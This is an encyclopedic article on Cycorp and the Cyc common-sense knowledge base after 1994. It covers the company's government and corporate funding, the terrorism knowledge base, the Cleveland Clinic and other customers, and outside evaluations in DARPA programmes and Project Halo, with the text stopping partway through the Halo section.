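# Cycorp after 1994: who paid for Cyc, what was released, and how it was judged

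## Cyc, the founding of Cycorp, and three views of what it achieved

Cyc (pronounced "syke", from "encyclopedia") is an artificial-intelligence system built around a very large store of common-sense knowledge that people have written by hand in formal logic. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, left a post at Stanford to start the project in 1984 and ran it until his death in August 2023. Cycorp, a private company in Austin, Texas, has developed and sold Cyc since January 1995.

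Most of this knowledge is the kind that nobody bothers to print. Lenat (1995) gave examples: you have to be awake to eat, you cannot remember events that have not happened yet, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. The AI programs that companies were buying in the 1980s had no such knowledge. They were expert systems, which answer questions in one narrow field using rules taken from specialists. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) wrote in *CYC* that large programs, especially expert systems, were brittle when they met problems their builders had not foreseen, and took too much labour to build. Lenat's favourite example of this brittleness was a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles. Yuxi Liu, in an April 2025 essay on the site *Yuxi on the Wired*, found him telling the story in 1987 and again in 2019.

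### How it works, and what the plan was

Cyc has a knowledge base, which holds the stored statements, and a set of inference engines, which are programs that derive answers from them. Each statement is an assertion, either a fact or a rule, in a logical language called CycL. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give about the smallest possible case:

- Fact: Andorra is a country.
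- Rule: for any x, if x is a country, then x has borders.
- Conclusion: Andorra has borders.

The approach saves work because nobody has to enter the conclusion. For example, telling Cyc that a moose is not a mouse, and doing the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take about a hundred million separate statements. Lenat's team instead used the biologists' classification of species and added one rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subdivision of the other.

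Most assertions hold by default, and exceptions can override them. Many are also true only in a certain context, so Cyc groups assertions that are true together in the same context into microtheories. For example, Jedi exist in the *Star Wars* microtheory but not in the real-world one. Cyc's ontology is the whole scheme of concepts, categories and relations that the assertions use.

Knowledge engineers, trained to turn what people know into formal statements, write the assertions (Cycorp calls its own "ontologists"). Lenat and Marcus describe how engineers found material. An engineer would read a sentence about a horse going into a barn "while its head was still wet" and ask why no reader thinks the barn has a wet head. The engineer would then take the answer, a piece of common sense about horses and barns, generalise it as far as possible while keeping it true by default, perhaps to "animals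 have heads", and write it in CycL.

In 1985 Lenat planned to spend ten years on this work. Davis (2016) recounts in *Evaluating CYC* that the first step was to encode 400 sample articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, together with all the background a reader needs to understand them. Some 30,000 articles were to follow. Lenat compared the work to priming a pump. He expected that with enough knowledge the system would start to learn by reading ordinary text, and that once it had caught up with what people already knew, it would run experiments and make discoveries of its own.

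### From MCC to Cycorp

Cyc got its first decade of funding from the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin that American companies had set up to counter Japan's "fifth generation" computer project. As MCC wound down, Lenat took the Cyc group out and in January 1995 formed Cycorp, a for-profit company with himself as chief executive. Its employees came to own almost all of the stock. Cycorp had to fund its work on Cyc through contracts with government agencies and businesses.

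At about the time of the move, Lenat's *CYC* (1995) put the effort so far at a person-century (100 years of one person's work) and the result at roughly 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written assertions. Mitchell Leslie, in a 2002 profile for *Stanford Magazine*, gave $60 million and 600 person-years. By Liu's count, the totals had reached about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years by 2022. Lenat and Marcus also give 2,000 person-years. The dollar figures are rougher, because Liu collected them from talks, interviews and company papers, and they are only as reliable as what Lenat and Cycorp chose to tell people. They are at least consistent, since both the 2002 and the 2022 totals come to $100,000 per person-year. The 2022 total works out to a little under $7 an assertion.

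### Lenat's forecasts

In 1995 Lenat expected Cyc to begin learning by reading and by discovery within ten years. In 2001, when Cyc had about 1.5 million assertions, he made more specific predictions. He expected volunteers on the internet to help enter knowledge, and the total to pass 100 million assertions by 2007, about as much as a typical person knows. By 2011, he predicted, Cyc would have absorbed what humanity had written down. He drew the journalist Clive Thompson a graph of this progress, which rose slowly until 2001, then steeply, then levelled off when Cyc had nothing left to read and could learn more only from its own experiments.

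The period of steep growth never came. Fifteen years after the target date, the knowledge base held less than a third of the 100 million. Liu finds that it had been doubling about every six years, a rate at which it would reach the 2001 target in about 2032.

Meanwhile Lenat had changed what he was promising. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) presented Cyc as ready for commercial use, and Lenat attributed the timing partly to "the doneness of Cyc". He said most of the remaining work concerned special fields such as finance or oncology. Cyc was still unfinished by the standard of the 1985 plan. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus wrote that staff still checked each assertion by hand before adding it, and that Cyc's understanding of English was often not good enough.

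Cyc's failure to learn by reading is more damaging than its shortfall in assertions, because all that knowledge was entered by hand so that Cyc could learn by reading. The number of assertions is a poor measure of progress, since one good rule can stand in for a hundred million facts, and a smaller knowledge base might simply be better organised.

### Three verdicts

Lenat said that Cycorp had done slow, unglamorous work that everyone else avoided, and that it had been profitable from the start and had never taken on debt. He thought other researchers kept hoping for a "free lunch", a clever algorithm that would spare them the labour of writing knowledge down. From the 1980s until his death, he saw neural networks as an example of this hope.

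The fullest statement of the case is his last paper, with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Its target is the chatbots of early 2023, which their makers had trained to produce plausible text, and which invented journal articles and court cases. For decisions where errors are costly, Lenat and Marcus want a system that can show each step of its reasoning and the source of each fact it used. Their main example is a parent watching a daughter take her first step. Is the parent smiling? The engine starts by assuming the opposite. It then combines the situation with six common-sense rules:

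1. A daughter is one of a person's children.
2. People love their children.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
5. When a person you love accomplishes something significant, learning of it makes you happy.
6. When something makes you happy, you smile.

After about six steps, the result contradicts the assumption, so the answer is yes, and the chain of steps explains why. Lenat and Marcus call the result an argument rather than a proof because each rule is only usually true. When arguments conflict, Cyc uses further rules to choose between them. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but in their example most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque, so Cyc follows the more specific argument and concludes that Fred of Vitoria speaks mainly Basque.

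The usual objection to such a system is that a logic rich enough to express what people say ("Ukraine hopes that the U.S. believes that Putin plans to...") is far too slow to reason in by any general method, so most builders of logical systems settle for a less expressive language. Cycorp kept the richer language and stored the same knowledge in several forms, each with a specialised reasoner that is fast on one type of problem. One reasoner handles chains such as "Austin is in Texas, Texas is in the United States" by working out all the links ahead of time. Cyc had 20 such reasoners in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. Lenat writes in a footnote that the team had quietly switched off the general theorem prover about a decade earlier, after it timed out on more than a million queries in a row.

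The paper acknowledges that Cyc's knowledge base is often not broad or deep enough and that Cyc is often too slow for conversation. So the two authors propose a partnership in which Cyc checks a chatbot's claims and supplies it with true statements to train on, while the chatbot drafts CycL for Cyc to correct. An early trial suggests that the drafts would need a lot of correction. When asked to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, GPT-3 produced CycL that represented the date, rather than a person, as touching the object.

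In the smiling example, the paper supplies the six rules that matter. A working system has to find them among tens of millions, and the paper reports no test of how often Cyc does. Davis had pointed to this difficulty seven years earlier, saying that avoiding distraction by the wrong rules is probably harder than having enough rules.

In *The Master Algorithm* (2015), the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI", arguing that it needed endless hand-fed data and could not develop on its own. Davis, who quotes the line, thinks it harsh and notes that Domingos has little use for knowledge-based methods of any kind. But Davis also reports that many specialists in representing knowledge for computers, who might have been expected to support Cyc, more or less agreed with Domingos.

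Liu argues for the same verdict in detail, relying largely on Lenat's own statements. Lenat said that his team had overcome the technical obstacles by 1990, that the pump was 95% primed by 2015, and that the company was in good financial health. According to the 2023 paper, Cyc was still not learning because it could not yet read English well enough. But Lenat had always held that understanding English depends on common sense, which Cyc was supposed to have, and that neural networks could not acquire common sense from scratch. By 2023 neural networks handled English better than Cyc did, and Lenat hoped they would translate for it. Liu calls this a near-contradiction. The criticism is fair but a little too simple, because Lenat and Marcus expected the translations to be wrong and wanted Cyc to repair them.

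Liu's other argument concerns what Cycorp sold. Every commercial use Liu could identify involved expert systems, database integration or information retrieval, which customers could also buy from Oracle or IBM. Cycorp partly agreed. Its speaker at a 2018 meeting of expert-systems pioneers said, "We are the last surviving large expert system company." But an expert system that draws on a ready-made stock of common sense may look the same from outside as one that does not. The missed forecasts show that Cyc did not become what Lenat said it would, but not whether it was useful for something less ambitious. Liu concludes, more cautiously than the word "failed" suggests, that there "remains no evidence" of general intelligence in Cyc and that Cycorp's secrecy has made matters worse.

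Davis and Marcus had reached a similar conclusion in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), but they drew no verdict from it. Ernest Davis is a computer scientist at New York University who has long worked on common-sense reasoning, and he and Marcus were sympathetic to the use of logic. They found it very hard for an outsider to work out what Cyc had accomplished. Nobody had published a systematic evaluation, though several organisations had run private ones. It was not even clear how much of the knowledge base dealt with common sense and how much with special subjects such as medical records or terrorism.

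Davis went further the next year in his note on how one might evaluate Cyc. The system has no single task, so there is no obvious way to score it. Its assertions are presumably almost all true, since people wrote them, so an evaluation would have to measure what is missing, and no one has a complete list of common-sense knowledge to compare it with. Newcomers find Cyc hard to use, so any serious test needs Cycorp's help. Davis did accept as solid evidence in the company's favor that its customers had kept paying for 30 years and must have been reasonably satisfied. He added that it is hard to know what that means without knowing how they used Cyc.

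Marcus wrote with both a critic and the founder of Cyc. In 2015 he and Davis wrote that outsiders could not tell what Cyc had achieved, and in 2023 he and Lenat recommended it as half of a trustworthy AI. These positions are compatible, since one can admire a design without having seen it measured. Marcus's obituary of Lenat, *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, calls him "light-years ahead of me" on the symbolic side of AI. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), the physicist and software maker Stephen Wolfram similarly praised Cyc as "a magnificent experiment" while mentioning that he had never managed to use it.

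Much of the disagreement is about facts. Did the results that customers paid for depend on Cyc's common-sense knowledge, or would an ordinary expert system have done as well? Did that knowledge help in tests set by people outside the company? How much of Cyc could outsiders check?

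## Who paid Cycorp, and what they got

By 2005 Cycorp had 54 employees. In *The Cost of Common Sense*, a profile published that year in MIT Technology Review, Wood wrote that the company cared about the services it sold chiefly because they paid for its research. Lenat told the magazine that the first substantial government contract came in 1996. Since then US agencies had supplied about half of the revenue. Companies had supplied the rest, mostly for "semantic maps", which let a user draw information from several databases with a single query.

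Lenat said that Cycorp had to "tack with the funding winds", and that perhaps only half of its funding pushed Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

According to Liu, the military had contributed about $25 million, or 42%, of the $60 million spent on Cyc by 2002. That total includes the MCC years, so if most of the military money arrived after 1995, the military's share of Cycorp's own income was higher.

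### The government sponsors

Most of the known government sponsors were in defence or intelligence. The most frequent was DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which often paid through the Air Force Research Laboratory. For example, Cycorp's *KRAKEN* (2004), a final report to that laboratory, names DARPA as the sponsor. It describes software that lets specialists enter knowledge without knowing logic. ARDA, the research office of the intelligence agencies, paid for work on answering analysts' questions. The National Science Foundation sponsored Northwestern University's *Analogy, Knowledge Integration, and Task Modeling Tools for Intelligence Analysts*, and Lenat was one of its three lead investigators.

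| Sponsor | Programme | Dates | Documented sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | High Performance Knowledge Bases | within 1997–1999 | none |
| DARPA | Rapid Knowledge Formation (KRAKEN) | 2000–2004 | none |
| ARDA | AQUAINT (question answering) | within 2001–2004 | none |
| Defense Department | not named | September 2001 to December 2004 | $700,000 |
| DARPA, through the Air Force | Total Information Awareness | November 2002 to November 2007 | $9,893,161 |
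| National Science Foundation | Knowledge Discovery and Dissemination | undated | none |
| Defense Department | BELLA (a teaching game) | from 2014 | none |

The $700,000 figure comes from OpenJurist's *Definitive Contract F3060201C0194 by Department Of Defense with Cycorp, Inc*, a copy of a federal contract record. The money may belong to one of the other programmes in the table, since the dates overlap. Press accounts also mention the CIA and the National Security Agency as customers but give no sums.

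Cycorp later moved towards commercial work. Liu estimates that military and intelligence agencies provided about half of its funding before 2010, and that companies have provided all of it since 2016. Lenat made a slightly weaker claim in 2021 and 2022, that Cycorp could stay profitable on corporate customers alone. There are no published accounts to check either statement against.

### The terrorism knowledge base

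Total Information Awareness was a plan to search government and private records together for signs of terrorism. CRN's *Anti-Terror Program Looks At Combing Personal Information*, an Associated Press story from February 2003, reported that Cycorp had won $9.8 million to work on a "prototype database". Lenat told the reporter that his researchers had already built a system to identify phone-calling patterns that terrorists overseas might produce. The contractors were using made-up data at the time.

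This award and Cycorp's terrorism knowledge base were the same contract, though Liu lists them as separate projects. SAM Daily's *Terrorism Knowledge Base* (2002), a copy of the official notice, records an award of $9,893,161 on 18 November 2002. EPIC's *Approved Contractors for BAA-02-08*, which the privacy group compiled from documents it obtained by suing the Defense Department, lists a Total Information Awareness contract with the same title, date and sum. Route Fifty's *Air Force awards contracts worth $54 million to support antiterror work* (2002) rounds the figure to $9.9 million and places the work under Genoa II, a DARPA programme meant to make antiterrorist teams faster and better coordinated.

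OpenJurist's *Definitive Contract F3060203C0007 by Department Of Defense with Cycorp, Inc* lists only $240,000 of the award as committed on signing, with completion due five years later. Spread evenly over those years, the award comes to about $2 million a year. At $100,000 per person-year, the rate that Cyc's overall totals imply, this would have paid for about 20 of the 54 employees.

The federal record also lists the contract as research and development, at cost plus a fixed fee, meaning the government covered Cycorp's expenses and added a set amount. This weakens Davis's argument from the loyalty of Cycorp's customers. An agency that funds research is often paying to find out whether something works, so its funding is weaker evidence of satisfaction than a company's repeat purchase would be.

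A public website with the same name has caused more confusion. The Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism (MIPT), a nonprofit, opened its Terrorism Knowledge Base at tkb.org in September 2004. Valceanu (2004), in *New Web Site Offers Extensive Information on Terrorist Incidents, Groups*, reported that MIPT had created it over the previous four years with funding from the Department of Homeland Security. SourceWatch's *MIPT Terrorism Knowledge Base* gives a different award number from Cycorp's. It also says that data came from the RAND Corporation, the University of Arkansas and the consultancy DFI International, whose staff led the design.

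The website and Cycorp's system were therefore separate projects. However, an online encyclopedia entry, *MIPT Terrorism Knowledge Base*, cites Cycorp's final report to the Air Force. Liu also dates Cycorp's system from 2004 to 2008, when the public website was running. Cycorp's contract began in 2002, and its final report appeared in April 2008.

By Cycorp's count, its terrorism knowledge base grew to more than 200,000 assertions, covering over 2,000 terrorists, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. A typical assertion gave the year in which a group was founded. Subject-matter experts with a little training entered these facts through forms called Fact Sheets. They typed short English phrases, which Cyc translated into CycL. When a phrase had more than one meaning, Cyc prompted them to choose one. For example, a "skating boy" might be a boy who is skating or a boy who skates professionally.

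The experts entered up to 100 facts an hour, or one every 36 seconds. Lenat's team had earlier needed about 80 minutes for each rule, including testing. But a founding date is much simpler than a rule about how the world works, so the faster rate does not mean that Cycorp had found a quick way to enter common sense.

Analysts got answers in four steps:

1. The analyst typed a question in fairly formal English.
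2. Cyc compared the question with keywords, sentence templates and rules of grammar, used its knowledge to rule out readings that made no sense, and offered the closest fragments of CycL.
3. The analyst clicked on the fragments that matched the intended meaning, and Cyc combined them into a full query.
4. The inference engines searched for answers and gave the chain of reasoning behind each one.

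One question was which terrorists could learn to make which biological agents. The answers included Masami Tsuchiya of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. Few databases record what a person could learn to do, so Cyc presumably inferred this from other facts about him.

Cycorp's researchers also had Cyc collect facts from the web. To find the founding date of Abu Sayyaf, a militant group in the Philippines, Cyc searched for phrases such as "Abu Sayyaf was founded in" and tried to interpret the words that came next. It then checked each candidate fact against the knowledge base and ran another search on the completed sentence.

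In a trial on 24 famous people, the researchers judged that 41 of the 137 different statements Cyc found did not reflect what the documents said. The knowledge base ruled out only 4 of the 41, and Cyc accepted the other 37. Common sense is a limited filter here because most false statements are not absurd. For example, nothing in Cyc contradicted the claim that Ed Buckham had founded Abu Sayyaf. He had founded the Alexander Strategy Group, which has the same initials as the Abu Sayyaf Group. In another search, Cyc recorded "Germany sells its soul" as a fact about German exports.

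### A question at the Cleveland Clinic

In 2007 the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, began working with Cycorp on a system to find patients for studies of heart surgery and related treatments. Liu traces the work through at least 2010. A researcher might look for "aortic valve replacement patients with a pericardial aortic valve", meaning people whose new heart valve is made of tissue from the sac around an animal's heart.

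The researcher types the phrase, and Cyc looks for pieces it can translate. It would need one fragment of CycL for the replacement operation and another for the type of valve. The researcher clicks on the right fragments, and Cyc combines them into one query. The query has to specify that the surgeon implanted this valve in this operation, because a patient may have had more than one.

Cyc next turns the query into SPARQL, a standard language for searching databases of linked facts, and sends it to the clinic's database, SemanticDB. This held about 120 million statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Cyc draws any further conclusions it needs from the records that come back and gives the researcher the matching cases, along with the reasoning that connects them to the question.

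In a 2019 talk, Lenat said that the project had required about 120,000 new assertions, or 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already in the knowledge base before the project. The 0.5% is consistent with the total of 24.5 million assertions he gave in 2018.

These figures are the best public evidence that a customer benefited from what Cycorp had already built. But they do not show how much of the reused material was common sense. It could have included medical knowledge from earlier projects, or basic definitions for handling dates and categories, which any query system needs. A high rate of reuse is also normal in software. Most of the code that runs when someone opens a new website was written by people other than its developer. A better test would compare Cyc's answers with those from a simpler system that had only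 the 120,000 new assertions and a standard set of database functions.

The project also used Oracle's software for storing linked facts, so Cyc was one part of the system. In 2016 MIT Technology Review reported that a newer version would let doctors enter requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart).

### Other customers

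Evidence for the other uses is much thinner. *A Knowledge-Based Approach to Network Security* (Shepard, Matuszek and colleagues, 2005) describes CycSecure, a product that used Cyc to assess the risks to a computer network. CycSecure had a trial with the computer emergency team of US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces. The drug company Glaxo used Cyc from about 1997, probably to manage a thesaurus of medical and chemical terms.

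Goldman Sachs is Cycorp's best-known commercial customer. Cade Metz wrote in *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) that the bank had used Cyc to monitor its technology systems. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023) mentions the bank in connection with detecting insider trading. Neither article reports results.

MathCraft, a game for 11- and 12-year-olds, grew out of the Defense Department's BELLA project and went on sale in 2016. The player teaches arithmetic to a computer character and corrects its mistakes. *Why "AI" is Only Half the Answer* (Lenat 2018), a set of slides for petroleum engineers, gives an example of how Cyc models such mistakes. A pupil solving 11x = 44 wrongly subtracts 11 instead of dividing by it, and also borrows every time they subtract in columns, even when there is no need. For 44 − 11, the units then give 14 −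 1 = 13 and the tens give 3 − 1 = 2, so the pupil writes 213. Cyc predicted this answer by combining the two errors, and some pupils do give it. Liu found no confirmed case of a school using MathCraft.

The surviving record of Lucid, a company founded in 2015 to sell Cyc, is mostly announcements. Its chief executive, Michael Stewart, told MIT Technology Review in 2016 that it was developing a personal assistant, working with banks and talking to other possible customers. The one result he described was a possible case of insider dealing. Cyc learned from an organisation chart that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, and concluded that they knew each other. Cycorp has also described expert systems for a chip manufacturer, an oil company and large banks, but it did not name the customers, so outsiders cannot check these accounts.

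Little public information is available about Cycorp since Lenat's death. Stanford Magazine described Cyc as an ongoing project in December 2023 but did not name a successor. Liu's list of customers, published in April 2025, has no entry that can be dated to after his death. It is unclear who now runs the company or what it sells.

### Did these customers need common sense?

Lenat answered that almost any program could use a layer of common sense to help it handle unexpected situations. By 2018, he said, building an application meant extending Cyc's knowledge "slightly". In one of his examples, an analyst looks for government buildings that terrorists damaged in Beirut in the decade before September 2001. A relevant report might mention only a 1993 pipe bomb attack on the French embassy in Lebanon, so a search for the analyst's words would miss it. To connect the report to the request, a program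 needs the facts that an embassy is a government building and that embassies are usually in the capital.

Another example in Lenat's slides is a staff database in which an employee's hiring date is 13 months before her date of birth. A programmer could write a one-line check for this, but only after thinking of the error, and Cyc is meant to catch errors that nobody has thought of.

This makes the question hard to settle with examples. Any example, once described, looks like something a conventional program could handle with one more rule. The inference about neighbouring desks is common sense, but a bank's compliance staff could have written that rule. To show an advantage, Cycorp would have had to report how often Cyc was right and how often it was wrong on cases its builders had not prepared for.

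Other examples in the slides depend mostly on specialist knowledge. In one, Cyc was asked which major US cities were particularly vulnerable to an anthrax attack. It defined a vulnerable city as one with a temperature above freezing, more than 100 people for each hospital bed, and over 100,000 animals nearby that could carry anthrax. Cyc had to find these figures in separate databases and combine them. It did use one piece of everyday knowledge, that pullets are chickens, to avoid counting the same birds twice.

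Cyc did have a practical advantage in this kind of work. Linking ten databases directly to one another takes 45 connections, while linking each of them to Cyc takes only ten. But any shared vocabulary would reduce the number of connections just as much, whether or not it included common sense. The rules for the oil industry are even more conventional. For example, an expert system of the 1980s could have used Cyc's rule that a moving mixture of fluids with very little gas is classified as "bubble flow".

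Some former employees had similar doubts. They wrote anonymously in an online discussion that Liu quotes, and nobody has verified their accounts. One suspected that some clients would have done better with tools built for their field, and that an ordinary database product could have delivered a large part of the results. Cyc might add "the extra 10% or whatever", this person wrote, but it was much more complicated to use. According to another comment, common sense played some part in customer projects, but much of the output came from hand-written algorithms. Former staff in the discussion also credited Cycorp with solving hard problems in large-scale reasoning and with successful commercial work.

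For most of the documented uses, then, a conventional system would probably have been enough. The case for common sense is strongest where a program has to work out what a person means. Lenat's example is the request "patients who had appendectomies in 2008 and 2009". Taken literally, this means patients who had their appendix out twice, and a database search would find none. Anyone who knows that people have only one appendix will understand "and" as "or". At the Cleveland Clinic, however, the researchers did much of this work themselves by clicking on the right meaning.

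## How Cyc did in tests run by others: the DARPA programmes and Project Halo

The best evidence of how Cyc compared with rival systems comes from three research programmes that tested it between 1998 and 2004; the accounts of Cycorp's commercial work include no such comparison. DARPA ran two of the programmes. Vulcan, the company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, paid for the third, a chemistry exam for computers called Project Halo.

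### High Performance Knowledge Bases

DARPA's High Performance Knowledge Bases programme (1996–2000) was a $34 million effort to find out whether researchers could build very large knowledge bases quickly and reuse them for new problems. *The DARPA High-Performance Knowledge Bases Project* (Cohen, Schrag and colleagues, 1998) describes the programme's first big test, in June 1998. The main task was to help intelligence analysts in a crisis. In the scenario, fighting between Saudi Arabia and Iran led to the closing of the Strait of Hormuz. One question was what risks Iran would face in closing the strait. A good answer was economic sanctions, because the closure would break an international norm and harm many countries.

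A contractor, Information Extraction and Transport (IET), set the questions with outside specialists. It gave the teams about 100 sample questions and templates with blanks for the country, the action and so on. The blanks allowed billions of questions, so the teams could not prepare an answer to each one in advance.

Two teams competed. The software company Teknowledge led one, with Cycorp as a partner and Cyc at the centre of its system. SAIC, a defence contractor, led the other, which combined smaller knowledge bases and reasoning programs from several universities and from SRI International, a research institute in California. For the first year's questions alone, Cycorp and Teknowledge added about 8,000 concepts and 80,000 assertions to Cyc, roughly 8% of the knowledge base at the time. Lenat later reported a figure of 0.5% for the Cleveland Clinic.

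Specialists marked more than 1,500 answers by hand, giving each up to three points for correctness, and the same for its explanation, its sources and the way the system had expressed the question in logic. After the first batch of 110 unseen questions, the teams had four days to improve their systems before a retest and a fresh batch of similar questions. IET then changed the scenario and repeated the cycle.

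Teknowledge's system answered more questions than SAIC's in every round and got more of them right. The gap in correctness was smaller when counting only the questions each system answered. Both got full marks for correctness on about 60% of these in the first unseen batch, and Teknowledge led by roughly ten percentage points after the scenario changed. Cohen and colleagues also looked at the lowest of the four marks for each answer, since a user might reject an answer for any serious fault. Teknowledge's lowest mark was a two or a three about twice as often as SAIC's, though neither system did very well by this standard.

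This is the best documented result for Cyc in a test that outsiders set, but it does not isolate the value of common sense. Cyc was a mature system with 13 years of work behind it, while the SAIC team was still assembling its parts. SAIC had also borrowed the top layer of Cyc's ontology, so Cycorp's work helped both teams.

Cyc did less well on another task, working out how soon an enemy could repair or get round a bombed bridge. Two of the four competing systems ran on Cyc, one from Teknowledge and one from the University of Edinburgh. Systems from the University of Southern California and George Mason University scored higher than both when problems attempted and accuracy were combined, and the judges rated their performance expert-level. Cyc's general knowledge did save some work. Teknowledge's engineers wrote one rule, that you must have control of a device to use it, and it applied to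 bulldozers, mine ploughs and vehicles for clearing rubble because Cyc already had a category that included everything these machines do.

The programme also measured how much of Cycorp's work other people could reuse. SRI's engineers began with a shared ontology of about 3,000 terms, largely from Cyc. They defined the rate of reuse as the share of the items needed for a task that they could take from the existing source. *Ontology Construction Tool Kit* (Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues, 2000) reports that the shared ontology supplied 16% of the knowledge base SRI built and 8% of the statements SRI's system used to answer questions. The ontology had everything SRI needed to represent time, but it had no concept of a ballistic missile, so the engineers added one under the existing category of weapons.

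These low rates are weak evidence against Cyc. The shared ontology contained categories and relations but no rules, so SRI was not reusing what Lenat regarded as Cyc's common sense. Chaudhri and colleagues also mention that reuse is harder because knowledge engineers prefer their own way of representing things to someone else's.

### Rapid Knowledge Formation and KRAKEN

In the first programme, knowledge engineers still had to learn each subject and translate it into logic. DARPA's next programme, Rapid Knowledge Formation (2000–2004), was meant to let subject-matter experts enter their knowledge themselves. Cycorp's system for this was KRAKEN.

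As with the terrorism knowledge base, a KRAKEN user types English and chooses between possible meanings. The program may also prompt the user to specify how general a statement or question is, for example whether "Do Americans eat dogs?" concerns all Americans or only some. When the user introduces a new concept, KRAKEN prompts for details, with questions based on the information Cyc holds about similar things. Another tool suggests a plausible missing fact when Cyc cannot answer a query.

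IET evaluated the system in the first two years. In the first year, graduate students in molecular biology spent weeks entering passages from an undergraduate textbook. Four of them wrote only three rules, which Cycorp called mediocre. One difficulty was that the textbook often described molecules as if they were acting on purpose. CycL does not allow its terms for deliberate action to apply to lifeless things, so the students could not enter such sentences as written.

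The second year's subject was military planning. Two military specialists had a week to describe two battle plans and write rules for criticising them. They entered 251 facts for one plan and 238 for the other, about 11 an hour against a target of 10. Cyc derived another 850 facts from these. The specialists also wrote ten rules, which were more complicated than those of the first year, and some built on others. Cycorp found it very encouraging that the specialists could write rules at all. In *Evaluating Expert-authored Rules for Military Reasoning*, Pool, Murray and colleagues judged rules of this kind on how well they criticised the plans and represented the knowledge, and reported both strengths and weaknesses.

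Cycorp ran the third year's evaluation itself. Its staff had noticed that military specialists explained their reasoning to one another with flowcharts, so they built a tool for drawing flowcharts that Cyc could follow. Three specialists used it for two weeks to show Cyc how to judge what soldiers can observe from a piece of ground. Each box in the chart held a question, such as which high ground lay between 0.25 and 18 kilometres from a route that attackers might take. An arrow led from that box to another with the question of whether vehicles could reach the high ground. The specialist then linked the two questions so that Cyc would check vehicle access only for the places it had found in answer to the first.

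The three specialists produced 522, 760 and 969 assertions, at 40 to 52 an hour. Cycorp's own ontologists managed 13 to 37 an hour over a similar period, but the company conceded that the ontologists' work may have been more complex and subtle. The comparison has other weaknesses. The tool wrote assertions automatically as the specialists drew, and the specialists had already drafted the chart and discussed it with Cycorp's ontologists. An ontologist also had to add a few boxes to join the pieces. The figures measure how fast people entered knowledge, and speed is useful only if Cyc then judges terrain well.

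### Project Halo's chemistry exam

Vulcan wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle", a program that would know much of science, teach students and assist researchers. It began with a six-month pilot to find out what existing systems could do, and set a difficult test to expose their weaknesses. It hired Cycorp, the German software company Ontoprise, and a team led by SRI with help from Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin.

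Each team received 50 sample questions and had four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. The pages covered the amounts of substances in reactions, reactions in water, and chemical equilibrium. These topics were part of the syllabus for Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry, a course that American school pupils can take for university credit. Vulcan chose these pages because they were largely self-contained and did not require a system to read diagrams or reason about uncertainty.

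Cycorp's system, OpenHalo, started from the 6,000 concepts in OpenCyc, the free version of Cyc. Cycorp added 8,000 concepts from the full Cyc and 1,000 new ones. Its engineers first encoded the general principles in the textbook, to avoid tailoring the system too closely to the sample questions, but had to rework much of this knowledge when they tried the questions. SRI's team instead started from the sample questions and worked out what knowledge each one needed. Ontoprise had no existing knowledge base, so it wrote its own.

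After four months, Vulcan locked the three systems on its own servers and released 100 unseen questions. The teams had two weeks to translate these into logic by hand, and a committee checked that the translations did not add or leave out information. The exam therefore tested the systems' ability to reason about chemistry, but not their ability to read English. Three chemistry professors each marked 168 components, giving up to one point for a correct answer and up to one for the explanation.

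| Part of the exam | Points for correctness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50 | SRI and Ontoprise about 70%; Cycorp slightly above 50% |
| Detailed answers (mostly calculations) | 80 | Cycorp slightly ahead |
| Free-form answers (mostly explaining concepts) | 38 | SRI well ahead |
| Whole exam | 168 | SRI first, Ontoprise second, Cycorp third, with small gaps |

All three systems did better than Vulcan had expected, and most of the professors gave them more than 40% for correctness. The teams compared this to a 3 on the AP scale of 1 to 5, close to the average human score of 2.82. The teams' estimate for the full syllabus used only SRI's results.

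### How OpenHalo lost marks

Cycorp's low multiple-choice score was partly due to its method. OpenHalo first tried to prove that one of the five options was correct. If it failed, it tried to prove options wrong, and it sometimes gave more than one letter as its answer. The professors gave no credit for such answers. On the other two teams, people had decided in advance which method the system should use for each question.

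One question asked what sodium azide breaks down into when it inflates a car's air bag:

- (a) sodium and water
- (b) ammonia and sodium metal
- (c) nitrogen and oxygen
- (d) sodium and nitrogen gas
- (e) sodium oxide and nitrogen gas

Suppose a system using OpenHalo's method has no information about the reaction, but has the fact that sodium azide contains only sodium and nitrogen. It can rule out (a), (c) and (e), because all three contain oxygen. To rule out (b), it also needs the fact that ammonia contains hydrogen. Without that, it is left with (b) and (d), and it gets no marks if it gives both letters. A student in the same position would guess and be right half the time.

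If Cycorp had matched the others' 70% in this part, it would have gained about ten points, or six percentage points on the whole exam. The gaps between the teams were so small that this might have changed their ranking.

Cycorp's explanations did worse for a different reason. They tended to include too many steps, because Cyc could put any step into English automatically, while SRI and Ontoprise wrote English templates for the steps they considered important. In one example from Cycorp's KRAKEN report, Cyc had to calculate the matching constant for the partner base of benzoic acid, whose acid-dissociation constant is 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Cyc gave the rule, divided the constant for water (10⁻¹⁴) by the acid's constant, and got 1.5873 × 10⁻¹⁰. It then added a line saying that this is approximately 1.59 × 10⁻¹⁰.

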